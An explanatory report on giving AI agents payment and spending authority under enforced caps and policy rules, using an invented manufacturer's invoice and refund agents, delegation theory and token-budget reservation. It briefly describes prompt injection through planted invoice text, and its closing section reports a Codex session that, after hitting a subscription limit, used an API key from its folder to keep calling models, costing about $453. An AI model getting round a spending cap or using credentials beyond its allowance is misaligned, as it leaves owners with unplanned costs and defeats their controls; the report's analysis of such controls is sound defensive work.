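# Giving AI agents more authority under automatic spending limits and policy rules: when it raises and when it lowers an organisation's risk

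## What is delegated, what is limited and what can be lost

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. It might search a database, read the results, then fill in a form or send a payment. Unlike ordinary business software, which follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, an agent gets a goal and some constraints and works out the steps as it goes. This makes it useful for work that has no set procedure, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything it will do. Companies have begun to connect agents to the systems that hold their money and records, and to let some of them act without a person approving each step. Instead, they rely on limits that software enforces, such as a spending cap or a rule that blocks certain actions.

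An agent's delegated authority consists of the actions it may take and the money it may commit. Whether more authority leaves an organisation better or worse off depends a good deal on what the limits measure, where they are applied, and which losses fall outside them.

### An agent that pays suppliers

The example used throughout is an invented manufacturer that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $2,500 each and totalling $5 million. Its accounts-payable agent matches each invoice to its purchase order and delivery record, compares quantities and prices, and pays the supplier if they agree. If they disagree, the agent looks for the reason, such as a part delivery, a duplicate invoice, or a price change agreed by email.

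Finance departments would probably not find the choice of example strange. Basware's *Finance Chiefs Struggling to Deliver in Face of Growing Pressure to Embrace* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 200 finance leaders in the US, UK, France and Germany, 72% of whom called accounts payable the most obvious starting point for agents. (Basware sells invoice software, so it had reason to like the answer.)

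Much of this work needs no agent. A fixed rule can release a payment when the invoice, order and delivery record match exactly. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) say teams should explain in writing why something simpler would not work before they build an agent. In one of their worked examples, a proposed code-review agent fails that test, largely because its steps are easy to list in advance. In accounts payable, the same test would leave exact matches to a rule and give the agent the exceptions. Those are presumably also the invoices most likely to result in a wrong payment.

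### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level, the agent may only read records such as invoices and orders. At the second level, it may also propose actions, for example by drafting a list of invoices to pay on Friday, which a clerk then enters in the bank's system. At the third level, the agent acts with approval. It prepares each payment itself, and the payment system holds the payment until a person approves it. At the highest level, the agent acts alone within limits, and a payment that satisfies every limit goes out immediately without anyone seeing it first.

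These levels apply to individual actions, so one agent can hold several. The manufacturer's agent might read every order, pay matched invoices of up to $10,000 without approval, need approval for larger ones, and be barred from changing a supplier's bank details. Arora and colleagues sort actions into three similar tiers: autonomous, advisory (the agent proposes and a human must approve) and prohibited. Their hospital discharge agent reads charts and compares medication lists by itself, drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. They consulted two senior practitioners on the scheme but have not yet tested it on working systems.

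The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, develops the same idea more fully. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow. The profile's seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and includes a register of "consequential events", those with a significant legal, financial, security or similar impact. For each event, the register records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and where it is escalated if something looks wrong.

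The playbook distinguishes autonomy, which is how freely an agent chooses its own steps, from authority, which is what it has permission to do. An agent with a lot of autonomy can still have little authority. For example, it may be free to search the order archive for an hour in any sequence but have permission only to read. Authority also does not grow when agents work together. If the accounts-payable agent starts a sub-agent to chase a missing delivery record, the sub-agent can do only what both agents' profiles allow.

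The World Economic Forum argues in its playbook that an approval checkpoint need not be a person and that, at scale, coded policy rules can do the job. Whether they can matters for the rest of this report, but the playbook cannot settle the question because it draws on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews rather than records of losses.

### Two ways of spending, and the limits on them

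Running an agent costs money because the model's provider charges for the tokens, or short units of text, that the model reads and writes. The tools the agent calls may charge as well. The agent may also spend the organisation's money on payments and purchases, and the payments-industry outlet PYMNTS reports that financial technology firms now offer corporate cards for agents to use. A cap on one kind of spending does not limit the other. The manufacturer's agent could overpay a supplier by $9,000 while using a few cents' worth of computing, or it could use up a month's computing budget in a loop without making a single purchase or supplier payment.

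The controls on both kinds of spending go by names that people often use loosely. They have fixed meanings here.

| Control | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Refuses further spending once the total reaches a set amount | Model use stops at $200 a day |
| Alert | Sends a message when spending passes a threshold, and stops nothing by itself | The finance manager gets an email at $150 |
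| Per-transaction limit | Sets the most that one payment or action may cost | $10,000 per payment |
| Cumulative limit | Sets the most that all payments or actions in a period may cost together | $300,000 a day |
| Policy rule | Checks a condition in software outside the model, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person | Pay only into bank accounts already on file |
| Approval | Lets one proposed action go ahead, on a person's decision | The finance manager releases a $40,000 payment |

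Some of these overlap. A cumulative limit works as a hard cap if the system refuses the next payment once spending reaches the limit. If the system only sends an email and carries on, the limit is an alert, though the firm may believe it has a cap. Per-transaction and cumulative limits also stop different errors. Fifty wrong payments of $9,000 each would all pass a $10,000 per-transaction limit, but the $300,000 cumulative limit would block the thirty-fourth if the agent had paid nothing else that day.

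### A limit in the instructions and a limit in the system

Suppose the manufacturer tells the agent, in its written instructions, never to pay more than $10,000 without asking. The model receives this rule as text, alongside the text of the invoice, the order and last month's emails. It then produces more text, including a request to the payment tool to pay a supplier $12,400. If the tool executes every request it receives, the firm's only protection against that payment is the model's tendency to follow its instructions. That tendency may be strong, but the model can misread the amount, lose track of the instruction in a long task, or treat a sentence that somebody planted in the invoice as a newer instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

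An enforced limit applies later, in the payment software. The software receives the same request, compares 12,400 with 10,000 and rejects it. It never processes the invoice's text, so no wording in the invoice can change the result.

This holds only if the agent cannot raise the limit or reach the bank by a route that skips the check. The check also covers only the fields in the request, so a payment of $8,000 to the wrong supplier passes a $10,000 limit.

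The World Economic Forum also distinguishes constraints in the model, set through training or prompts, from those in the surrounding software, set through tool restrictions and policy checks. It tells organisations to concentrate on controls that they can observe and enforce at the system level. Under its profile, the control design is not complete until every boundary in the authority section has a technical enforcement point, and no critical boundary may rely solely on another AI system to monitor it.

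Arora and colleagues make a slightly different complaint, that teams bury decisions about authority in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. Some of these do enforce those decisions, but a finance director is unlikely to look there and so may not know what she has delegated.

### What the organisation can lose

Exposure means the losses an organisation may suffer, and describing them takes two numbers. Expected loss is the average loss per year, calculated as the sum of each possible event's cost multiplied by its yearly probability. Tail loss is the loss in a bad case, such as the amount that losses exceed in only one year in a hundred.

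Expected loss alone does not adequately describe an organisation's risk, as some made-up figures show. The manufacturer's agent handles 24,000 invoices a year. If it gets one payment in 500 wrong, and the firm fails to recover an average of $1,000 on each, mistakes cost $48,000 a year. Suppose that a fraud also succeeds about once in twenty years, and the agent pays false invoices up to the daily limit for two days before anyone notices. That costs $600,000, or an average of $30,000 a year. The expected loss is then $78,000 a year, but most years cost around $48,000 and a year with the fraud costs around $648,000. A finance department can budget for the ordinary years, but a control that lowers the average loss may leave the risk of the rare, large loss (the tail) unchanged.

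Losses come from mistakes, misuse and runaway spending. Mistakes include paying an invoice twice or reading $950 as $9,500. Misuse means that a person exploits the agent's authority for their own ends, such as an outsider who hides an instruction in an invoice or an employee who knows that nobody looks at payments below $10,000. Runaway spending happens when the agent keeps repeating an action, such as retrying a failed lookup thousands of times or starting sub-agents that start further sub-agents. The World Economic Forum lists planning loops, repeated tool calls and excessive model use among the causes, and suggests spending caps, thresholds on the cost per task and rate limits. Arora and colleagues say a common cause is specifications that lack stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must hand the task back. This seems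 right, though they don't count how often it happens.

Mistakes and misuse can also spread across agents in a way that human error mostly does not, since clerks who misread invoices tend to do so in different ways. The World Economic Forum warns that many of a company's agents may run on the same underlying model, so a single weakness can affect all of them at once. This shifts more of the risk towards rare but very large losses.

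An agent can also cause losses without making a payment. While clearing out duplicates, the accounts-payable agent might delete the records of live suppliers. It might email one supplier's price list to a competitor, or write to a supplier accepting a 6% price rise for next year. Any of these could cost more than the largest payment the agent can make, and the payment system would not record it because no money has moved. The World Economic Forum treats the power to make binding commitments as a separate form of authority that an organisation has to grant explicitly, and it calls for stricter limits on actions that nobody can reverse. Emailing a price list to a competitor is one such action, whereas a deleted record can be restored from a backup.

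### How far firms go now

The finance chiefs surveyed for PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025) were more willing to let AI give advice than to let it act. About 52% would let autonomous AI suggest changes to liquidity (roughly, the cash a firm has at hand) or to the timing of payments. Fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets, and the same was true of reconciling accounts between companies in the same group and of running the month-end close.

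PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 60 chief financial officers at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion between 23 and 31 October 2025, so 52% is 31 people. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, which is too wide to conclude that a majority of such officers hold this view. The two answers also concern different levels of authority, because the AI would only suggest payment timing but would itself reallocate budgets. The survey therefore does not show that finance chiefs trust AI more with cash than with budgets. Although most respondents would not let agents reallocate budgets, 43% expected large efficiency gains within a year from agents that do so.

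Companies appear at least as cautious in later surveys from the same group. In May 2026 it surveyed 60 technology executives at US firms of similar size. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* reports that every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up, and no firm fully allowed autonomous action. In November, PYMNTS Intelligence's *The PYMNTS Agentic Edge Index* found that 78% of large US companies limited agents to reading company directories, while 20% were willing to let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.

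Other surveys find much more delegation. EY (2026), the accounting and consulting group, surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries in July and August. It found that 41% of their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. But TCS (2026), an Indian IT services company, reports that 10% of enterprises let agents execute decisions without human approval across multiple functions.

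Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents, and a person may still have to release a transaction that an agent "initiates". TCS set a higher bar by requiring more than one function. Respondents may also have different things in mind, since one in four of the finance leaders in Basware's survey said they did not fully understand what an AI agent looks like in practice. All of these figures count firms, so a company whose agent may settle $50 invoices counts as much as one whose agent may sign a ten-year lease.

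They also do not yield a loss rate. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year, but that includes wrong actions that a control blocked before they had any effect, and EY did not measure severity. About a third did not report being able to immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

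## How limits change the average loss and the worst loss

The expected loss from mistakes, such as the $48,000 a year on the manufacturer's invoices, is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = number of actions × error rate × average loss per error

A spending limit mainly reduces the loss from each mistake. It doesn't make the agent more accurate, and a firm that trusts its limits may well let the agent take more actions. Whether the firm's overall risk falls depends on which effect is larger.

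### What a per-transaction limit does to the average

Suppose the manufacturer has another agent, which refunds customers for damaged or missing goods. It makes 10,000 payments a year and gets 1% of them wrong. (The rate is invented, and a real firm would have to measure its own.) Of those 100 errors, 99% cost $200 each, typically because the customer had no right to the refund. The other 1% cost $50,000 each, for example because the agent refunded a whole shipment instead of one box. The average error costs 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $698, so the expected loss is $69,800 a year. The $50,000 errors account for more than two thirds of that, though they happen only about once a year.

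Now the payment system enforces a per-transaction limit of $1,000. If S is the loss from an error and c is the limit, the loss becomes min(S, c), the smaller of the two. The $200 errors still cost $200, and the $50,000 error costs at most $1,000. The average error falls to $198 + $10 = $208 and the expected loss to $20,800 a year. The limit removes 70% of the expected loss without preventing any of the ordinary errors.

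Using min(S, c) is slightly pessimistic, because the firm loses nothing on a $50,000 refund that the software rejects outright. But the agent may then try a smaller amount, so c is the safer figure. The limit also stops correct refunds above $1,000, which somebody now has to approve or make by hand. The $20,800 doesn't include that person's time.

The calculation holds only where the loss is the amount paid. A $40 refund passes the limit even if the agent's message to the customer also accepts liability for an injury. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes software that prices each of an agent's actions before it happens. The software sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. Only actions that transfer money have an amount attached. It classifies changes to data by whether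 the firm can reverse them. A payment that also binds an outside party counts as a commitment, because the firm can't set in advance a price for releasing itself from an obligation to someone else. The software sends such an action to a person rather than reducing it to an acceptable size. For a proposed deletion, it writes a log entry and deletes nothing.

Chen tested the scheme on database changes, on refunds, and on records of retail and airline customer service. The reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority differed by a factor of 22 between these settings, so a limit that suits one kind of work is a poor guide to the right limit for another.

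### New work and displaced work

Encouraged by the lower expected loss of $20,800, the manufacturer lets the refund agent make 50,000 payments a year. With the same error rate and the same limit, the expected loss is 500 errors × $208 = $104,000, which is more than the $69,800 the firm was losing before it had a limit. The expected loss passes $69,800 when volume exceeds roughly 33,600 payments, about 3.4 times the original (698 ÷ 208).

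Whether the firm is worse off depends on where the extra 40,000 payments come from. They could be payments that the firm would not have made before because a clerk's time cost more than the gesture was worth, such as small goodwill payments for late deliveries. In that case, the firm loses $34,200 a year more than it did with no limit. This may still be a good decision, since each added payment has an expected loss of only $2.08 and might keep a valuable customer. But the firm would be accepting more risk in return for more business, and the limit would not have made it safer.

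Alternatively, clerks in the sales offices may already have been making those payments, with the same 1% error rate and no limit. If nobody was enforcing a limit on any of the 50,000 payments, the firm was losing 500 × $698 = $349,000 a year. Moving all the payments to the limited agent cuts that to $104,000.

This second result depends heavily on the assumption that the clerks made errors as often as the agent. If they got only 0.3% of payments wrong, the change would barely reduce the firm's losses. The firm could also have cut the clerks' losses to $104,000 by giving them the same $1,000 limit. On these figures, the $245,000 saving comes from the limit, and using the agent saves only wages. The fair comparison is between an agent with limits and people with limits, though firms often set no limits for people.

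The best evidence on how much new work agents create comes from software development. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews research on coding agents, including a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that autonomous agents raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but releases to users by only 30%. Agents therefore seem to produce a lot of extra output, much of which is never released. If the manufacturer's payments grew as much as commits did, they would reach 2.8 times the original volume, still below the break-even of 3.4. Code is a loose comparison, however, because the money for a useless refund has already left the bank account, so the manufacturer can't simply discard it as a developer would a useless commit.

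### When one fault repeats

If errors occur independently, as assumed so far, the per-transaction limit also greatly reduces losses in bad years. With 10,000 payments and no limit, a one-in-a-hundred bad year would include about four of the $50,000 errors and cost about $220,000. With the $1,000 limit, such a year would cost about $26,000, not much more than an average year.

Software errors often share a cause. Suppose an update changes the layout of the order file, and the agent reads a customer number as the amount of the claim. Every refund it then proposes is too large, and after the system rejects a few, the agent starts paying $1,000 each time, which the per-transaction limit allows. Over 5,000 payments the firm loses $5 million, nearly 200 times the "bad year" of the previous paragraph. Even if a fault like this happened only once a century, it would add $50,000 a year to the expected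 loss, bringing it to $70,800, about what it was before the firm had a limit.

Only a cumulative limit bounds the total loss from a repeated fault. If refunds may not exceed $20,000 a day, a fault that nobody notices for three days costs at most $60,000. This holds whatever the fault's cause or likelihood, but the firm still needs to notice the fault and count every payment towards the same total.

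Limits on each agent can fail to keep a firm's total exposure within its tolerance when many agents act at once. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulates a firm with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent has a limit of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it can order. The firm tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day, meaning money it could not get back by cancelling or reselling. When a supplier's price jumps, all fifty agents have the same good reason to buy at once. Every order is within its own agent's limits, yet the firm's exposure exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs of the simulation, averaging 2.4 times that amount. Exposure stayed within the tolerance with ten agents and reached 48 times the tolerance with a thousand.

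The last figure is twenty times as large because Mohammadi kept the $250,000 fixed while the number of agents grew twentyfold. The simulation shows how separate limits can fail together, but not how often they do, because the size of the buying rush was one of its inputs.

Mohammadi's remedy is a single budget shared by all the agents. Before each order goes out, software reserves part of the order's value against the budget, and refuses the order if too little is left. The reserved amount is an estimate of the loss that would remain after cancellation and recovery, set so that the actual loss exceeds it in only one case in twenty. With this budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders, the shared budget let through $459,000, while the separate limits let through the full amount.

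A circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once losses reach the tolerance, did worse. Losses ended slightly over the tolerance when the breaker received loss figures instantly, and at 2.2 times the tolerance when the figures arrived late. By the time the breaker halted the agents, they had already placed the orders. An alert has the same problem, even when somebody reads it promptly.

The shared budget let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and some of the refused orders would have saved money if the price really was about to climb further. The budget also depends on estimates. As Mohammadi acknowledges, the firm can lose more than its budget if someone has put an order in the wrong category, or if the estimates ignore a cause that several orders share. A cumulative limit in plain dollars needs no such estimates, but it treats a draft order that the firm can cancel tomorrow like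 a contract it must honour for ten years.

Chen's scheme does not seem to limit the total loss from small payments. Payments below its monetary cap don't draw on the agent's reserve, so a fault that repeated a small refund 5,000 times would not deplete it. A firm that adopted the scheme would still want a cumulative limit on these payments.

The same kind of accounting can work within a single task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a tail-risk budget shared across an agent's steps. Before each step, software compares the step's estimated risk with the remaining budget. If the risk is lower, the step goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead but is the last. If the risk is higher, the agent must propose a different step. Repeated attempts may favour steps whose risk the software has underestimated, because those are more likely to pass.

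### An agent that always wants to spend a little more

Economists have mostly studied agents who make no mistakes but want something slightly different from what their employer (the "principal") wants. The agent in these models is a person, such as a division manager, who knows things the principal does not. Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. If the principal gives the manager freedom, she benefits from his knowledge, but he uses some of that freedom to suit himself. She can't pay him to behave otherwise, so she can only choose which decisions he may take.

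In many versions of this problem, the principal does best by allowing everything up to a cap. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied cases where the principal and agent cannot use payments to settle their differences. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave general conditions under which allowing an unbroken range of decisions is best, and showed that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

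In the simplest case, another of the manufacturer's agents orders packaging each week. The right amount for the firm to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $10,000. Only the agent knows θ, but it always prefers to spend θ + b. If the agent spends y, the firm's loss is (y − θ)², so spending $2,000 too much is four times as bad as spending $1,000 too much.

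Without delegation, the firm does best to order 1/2 every week, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With delegation and no cap, the agent always spends b too much and the expected loss is b². With a cap at k, the agent spends θ + b as long as this is below k, and otherwise spends exactly k. The expected loss is then

b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³]/3

where the first term covers the weeks in which the agent gets its way and the second covers the weeks in which the cap binds. The slope of this expression as k rises is b² − (1 − k)², which is zero at k = 1 − b. With the cap at that point, the expected loss comes to b² − (4/3)b³.

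Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general rule behind this result. The cap should equal the amount the firm would choose if it knew only that the agent had hit the cap. Here, the agent hits the cap when θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1, so the cap should be the midpoint, 1 − b. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that the firm can't do better even with rules that involve chance. They also showed that once b exceeds 1/2, the firm should ignore the agent and order 1/2 every week.

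| Agent's bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with no delegation | Loss with no cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.2, the agent would overspend by $2,000 each week without a cap, and the best cap is $8,000. This cap reduces the loss by about a quarter. It has no effect when the right order is below $6,000, which happens in three weeks out of five. The agent still overspends by the full $2,000 in those weeks, and they account for more than four fifths of the remaining loss. A tighter cap would prevent more of the overspending, but it would also block more of the large orders that the firm needs.

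At b = 0.3, an uncapped agent does more harm than the firm would by guessing 1/2, but a capped agent does less. A cap can therefore make it worthwhile to delegate a job that the firm should otherwise keep.

A cap on total spending across many orders limits overspending much better than a cap on each order. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, shows that when the agent's bias is the same on every decision, the cap becomes a ceiling on a weighted average of its actions. With many independent decisions, the result comes close to what the principal would choose if she knew everything the agent knows.

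In the packaging example, suppose the agent has 100 orders to place and a total spending limit of $500,000, which is what the firm expects to need. Without the limit, the agent would add $2,000 to each order. With it, the agent has no reason to favour one order over another, so it trims them all equally and ends up close to the right amount on each. Some loss remains because the 100 orders together may need a little more or less than $500,000. This loss is about 1/1,200, or 0.0008, per order, compared with 0.029 under the best cap on single orders.

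This assumes that the agent knows what all 100 orders require before it places the first, and that the amounts needed don't all rise together. If a busy season doubles the packaging needed on every product line, the total will be too low. The total must also be close to what the firm needs. The manufacturer's limit of $300,000 a day on supplier payments would do little against steady overspending, because ordinary payments come to about $240,000 a working day and the agent could overspend by a quarter every day without exceeding the limit.

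### Which assumptions fit software

Some of the theory's assumptions fit software agents better than people. The models exclude bonuses, which would not motivate an invoice agent. They also assume that the principal keeps to the limit she has announced. Payment software applies a limit every time unless somebody changes the setting, whereas a manager may waive her own rule for a persuasive colleague.

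The assumption that the firm knows the agent's bias is much less plausible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises the classic models on this point, and treats both the AI's aims and its abilities as uncertain. In the packaging example, suppose the firm believes that b is 0.2 and sets the cap at $8,000, but b is really 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.088, slightly worse than not delegating. With the correct cap of $6,000, it would be 0.075.

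If the firm can't estimate the bias, it can look for the limit that gives the best result with the worst agent it might have. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) solves this problem for a principal who delegates several decisions and is unsure of the agent's preferences. The answer may be a budget or a quota that leads every type of agent to make the same choices, as if it shared the principal's aims. This is probably the best theoretical argument for cumulative limits on software whose bias nobody can measure well.

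*Friend or Foe* (2025) also covers an AI whose goal is to harm the person who relies on it, and how to restrict its information and freedom so that the worst outcome stays tolerable. An outsider who plants instructions in an invoice may be able to make even an ordinary invoice agent behave in much the same way. The agent's bias could then change from one invoice to the next, so no cap based on last month's payments would be right.

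Many of an agent's errors don't come from a preference for spending more. It may misread $950 as $9,500 on one invoice and $9,500 as $950 on the next. A spending cap can catch only the overpayments. The manufacturer could underpay its suppliers by thousands of dollars a week without reaching any limit, and discover the problem only when one of them stopped delivering.

The simple model also assumes that the agent already knows θ. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to work to find it out. The best set of permitted decisions may then leave out the choice the agent would make without looking, such as the usual $5,000 order, while still allowing larger and smaller ones. This gives the agent more to gain from finding out whether the right amount is higher or lower. With a software agent, a firm can require this work more directly, through a policy rule that blocks the order until the agent has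 fetched this week's stock count.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models an employee who has less reason to look for good projects if he expects his boss to overrule him. Delegation restores his initiative, but his boss loses some control over which projects go ahead. This is one of the main arguments for delegating to people, and it mostly doesn't apply to software. An invoice agent has no career to advance, and there's no obvious reason why it would read a delivery record less carefully because a manager might reject the payment. The paper's other main argument, that people are more willing to take a job that lets them make some of their own decisions, doesn't apply to software either. Delegating to an agent does still save the manager's time.

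### Money, risk and attention

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with too many decisions to make can't inform herself about each one, so she approves whatever her subordinate proposes, which gives him real authority while she keeps formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that choose which options managers see and how to present the trade-offs. If the manufacturer's finance manager releases 300 payments in an hour, the agent is in practice acting alone, despite her nominal approval.

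Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the agent acts first and the principal can later reverse the decision at a cost. The principal then steps in only when enough is at stake. If recovering a mistaken refund costs $300 in staff time, the manufacturer will chase the $1,000 errors and write off the $200 ones. Each of these choices makes sense on its own, but the small, common errors may continue for a long time.

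Bhati proposes to count attention along with the other costs in what he calls an "autonomy budget". Each task uses up money, risk and human attention, and an agent should have only as much freedom as all three budgets allow. Among the possible ways of doing a task, the organisation picks the one with the highest value of

expected value of finished work − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failures − ν × human attention

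where λ, μ and ν are weights that the organisation sets for itself. Bhati developed the idea for software teams and presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested.

Even so, it is useful for estimating how much staff time a limit requires. Suppose that 4% of the refund agent's 50,000 payments a year exceed the $1,000 limit, and that a person spends six minutes reviewing each one. That takes 200 hours a year, up from 40 when the agent made 10,000 payments. If the team doesn't have 200 hours, it will either fall behind or start approving refunds without reading them.

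If the firm raised the limit to $2,000, the average error would cost $218 instead of $208, and the expected loss would rise from $104,000 to $109,000. If the change also halved the number of refunds that need approval, it would save reviewers 100 hours and add $5,000 to the expected loss. The higher limit would then be worthwhile if an hour of a reviewer's time is worth more than $50.

But the change also doubles the damage that a repeated fault could do over 5,000 payments, from $5 million to $10 million. The formula omits this because it counts only the expected loss from failures. Bhati does require the choice to meet security and policy constraints, which could include a cumulative limit. If refunds were capped at $20,000 a day, the higher per-transaction limit would not change the worst daily loss from mistaken refunds.

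## Caps on what an agent costs to run

The manufacturer's limits on refunds and supplier payments don't cover the bill for the model, which has its own hard cap of $200 a day. To enforce the cap, software has to check before each call to the model whether enough money remains, when the cost of the call is still unknown.

### One metered call

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). Suppose a million input tokens cost $3 and a million output tokens cost $15. The invoice agent is looking into a disputed invoice, and its next call contains 20,000 tokens of orders, delivery records and emails. The call also sets a maximum length for the answer, here 2,000 tokens. The software then goes through four steps:

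1. **Estimate.** The input costs $0.06 and the output at most $0.03, so the call should cost no more than $0.09.
2. **Reserve.** The software adds up what the agent has spent today, what it has set aside for calls still in progress, and the new $0.09. If the total is $200 or less, it sets the $0.09 aside.
3. **Send or refuse.** With the money set aside, the call goes to the provider. Otherwise the software refuses it, and the agent has to stop or ask for more.
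4. **Reconcile.** The answer turns out to be 400 tokens long, so the call cost $0.066. The software records that amount as spent and releases the other $0.024.

Let S be the money spent so far today and R the money reserved for calls in progress. The software reserves a call's estimated cost only if S + R would stay within $200. When the call finishes, S rises by its actual cost and R falls by its estimate. If no call costs more than its estimate, S + R can't rise when a call finishes, so S never passes $200.

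The argument assumes that estimates are never too low, that two calls never reserve the same money, that the software learns the actual cost promptly, and that the agent has no other way to reach the model. In practice, each of these assumptions sometimes fails.

### Estimates that are too low, or much too high

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, built software that reserves money in this way and tested it on several providers' models. It estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text in bytes, which is fast but crude. For Anthropic's models it doubles the result, because the raw estimate fell short by a factor of up to 1.88 on requests with complicated tool descriptions. In 160 live runs, spending never passed the cap and the software never wrongly refused a call. (With no failures in 160 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.)

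This safety comes from setting aside far more than most calls need. Khan's default estimator reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. The average was 6.2 times, though for half the calls it was about 2.5 times or less. For an agent that makes one call at a time, this hardly matters until the budget is nearly gone, because the unused money is returned when the call ends. It matters more to a firm that pays in advance and runs many calls at once. In Khan's example, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each must commit $3,000 a day to cover $500 of use. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, reduces the reservation to almost exactly the actual cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

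Costs are harder to estimate for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text that the user doesn't see before they answer. Providers bill for this hidden text, and according to Khan the maximum output length doesn't limit it. If the model writes 30,000 hidden tokens about the disputed invoice before its 400-token answer, the call costs $0.516, nearly six times the $0.09 that the software reserved.

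The software records a call's true cost when the call ends, so an agent that makes one call at a time can exceed its cap by no more than the error in one call's estimated cost, about $0.43. If the agent has spent $155 of a $200 daily cap and then starts 500 such calls at once, the software reserves $45 for them and allows them all. The day's bill comes to about $413.

Khan therefore recommends that firms using reasoning models rely first on the provider's settings for how much a model may reason, and use reservation as a backup. Some of developers' early attempts to estimate the hidden reasoning text in advance were wrong by a factor of ten. A firm can check which tokens its output limit covers by comparing a few long calls with the bill.

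### Several agents, one balance

An agent that splits its work among sub-agents can overspend even if every cost estimate is right. Suppose $10 remains in the budget and five sub-agents are each about to start a task that will cost $4. Each one's software checks the balance first. If all five checks happen before any $4 is reserved, all five tasks go ahead and cost $20 in total.

The usual remedy is a lock, which makes the software finish checking and reserving for one sub-agent before it starts on the next. Two of the five tasks then go ahead, and the software refuses the other three. In Khan's tests, code without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while a properly locked version overspent in none. The lock is simple. For a single agent, a four-line counter kept to the cap as well as Khan's full program of more than a thousand lines.

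Programmers do forget locks, however, and the main advantage of Khan's program is that it makes this mistake impossible. Khan wrote it in Rust, a programming language that can forbid code from copying a value. One agent can pass a budget to another, but code that tries to use the same budget twice won't run. This protection works only within a single running program, so a firm whose agents run on several machines needs a shared service to track the balance. It also helps only firms that write their agents in Rust, and none of the 21 projects Khan surveyed did so.

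Another approach is to divide the budget in advance. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose giving each agent a written contract that sets out its task, tools, deadline and budgets for tokens, calls and money. An agent may pass part of its budget to sub-agents, but their shares can't add up to more than the agent's own budget. If the invoice agent has 100,000 tokens and gives two sub-agents 40,000 each, it has 20,000 left. Ye and Tan report no violations of this rule in their tests.

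The rule governs how agents share out a budget, but a sub-agent can still use more than its share. Ye and Tan define a contract as ending once token use reaches the budget, and they note that use can be observed only afterwards. A sub-agent that has used 9,000 of its 10,000 tokens could therefore make one more call of 4,000 and stop at 13,000. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the tokens before the call, as in the four steps above. Dividing the budget also leaves some of it unused, because one sub-agent may run out with its task half done while another has plenty to spare.

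In tasks where agents repeatedly revise their work, Ye and Tan found that contracts cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. Any limit that stops the longest runs would be expected to reduce variance sharply, but a finance department that has to budget for the bill may still value the predictability as much as the saving.

### Spending that goes around the cap

A usage counter covers only the calls that pass through it. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When one session reached the usage limit of the user's ChatGPT subscription, it wrote scripts that called OpenAI's models through the company's API, which bills by the token. The scripts used an API key from a file in the agent's working folder. They made 1,917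 requests in a day, which cost about $453.

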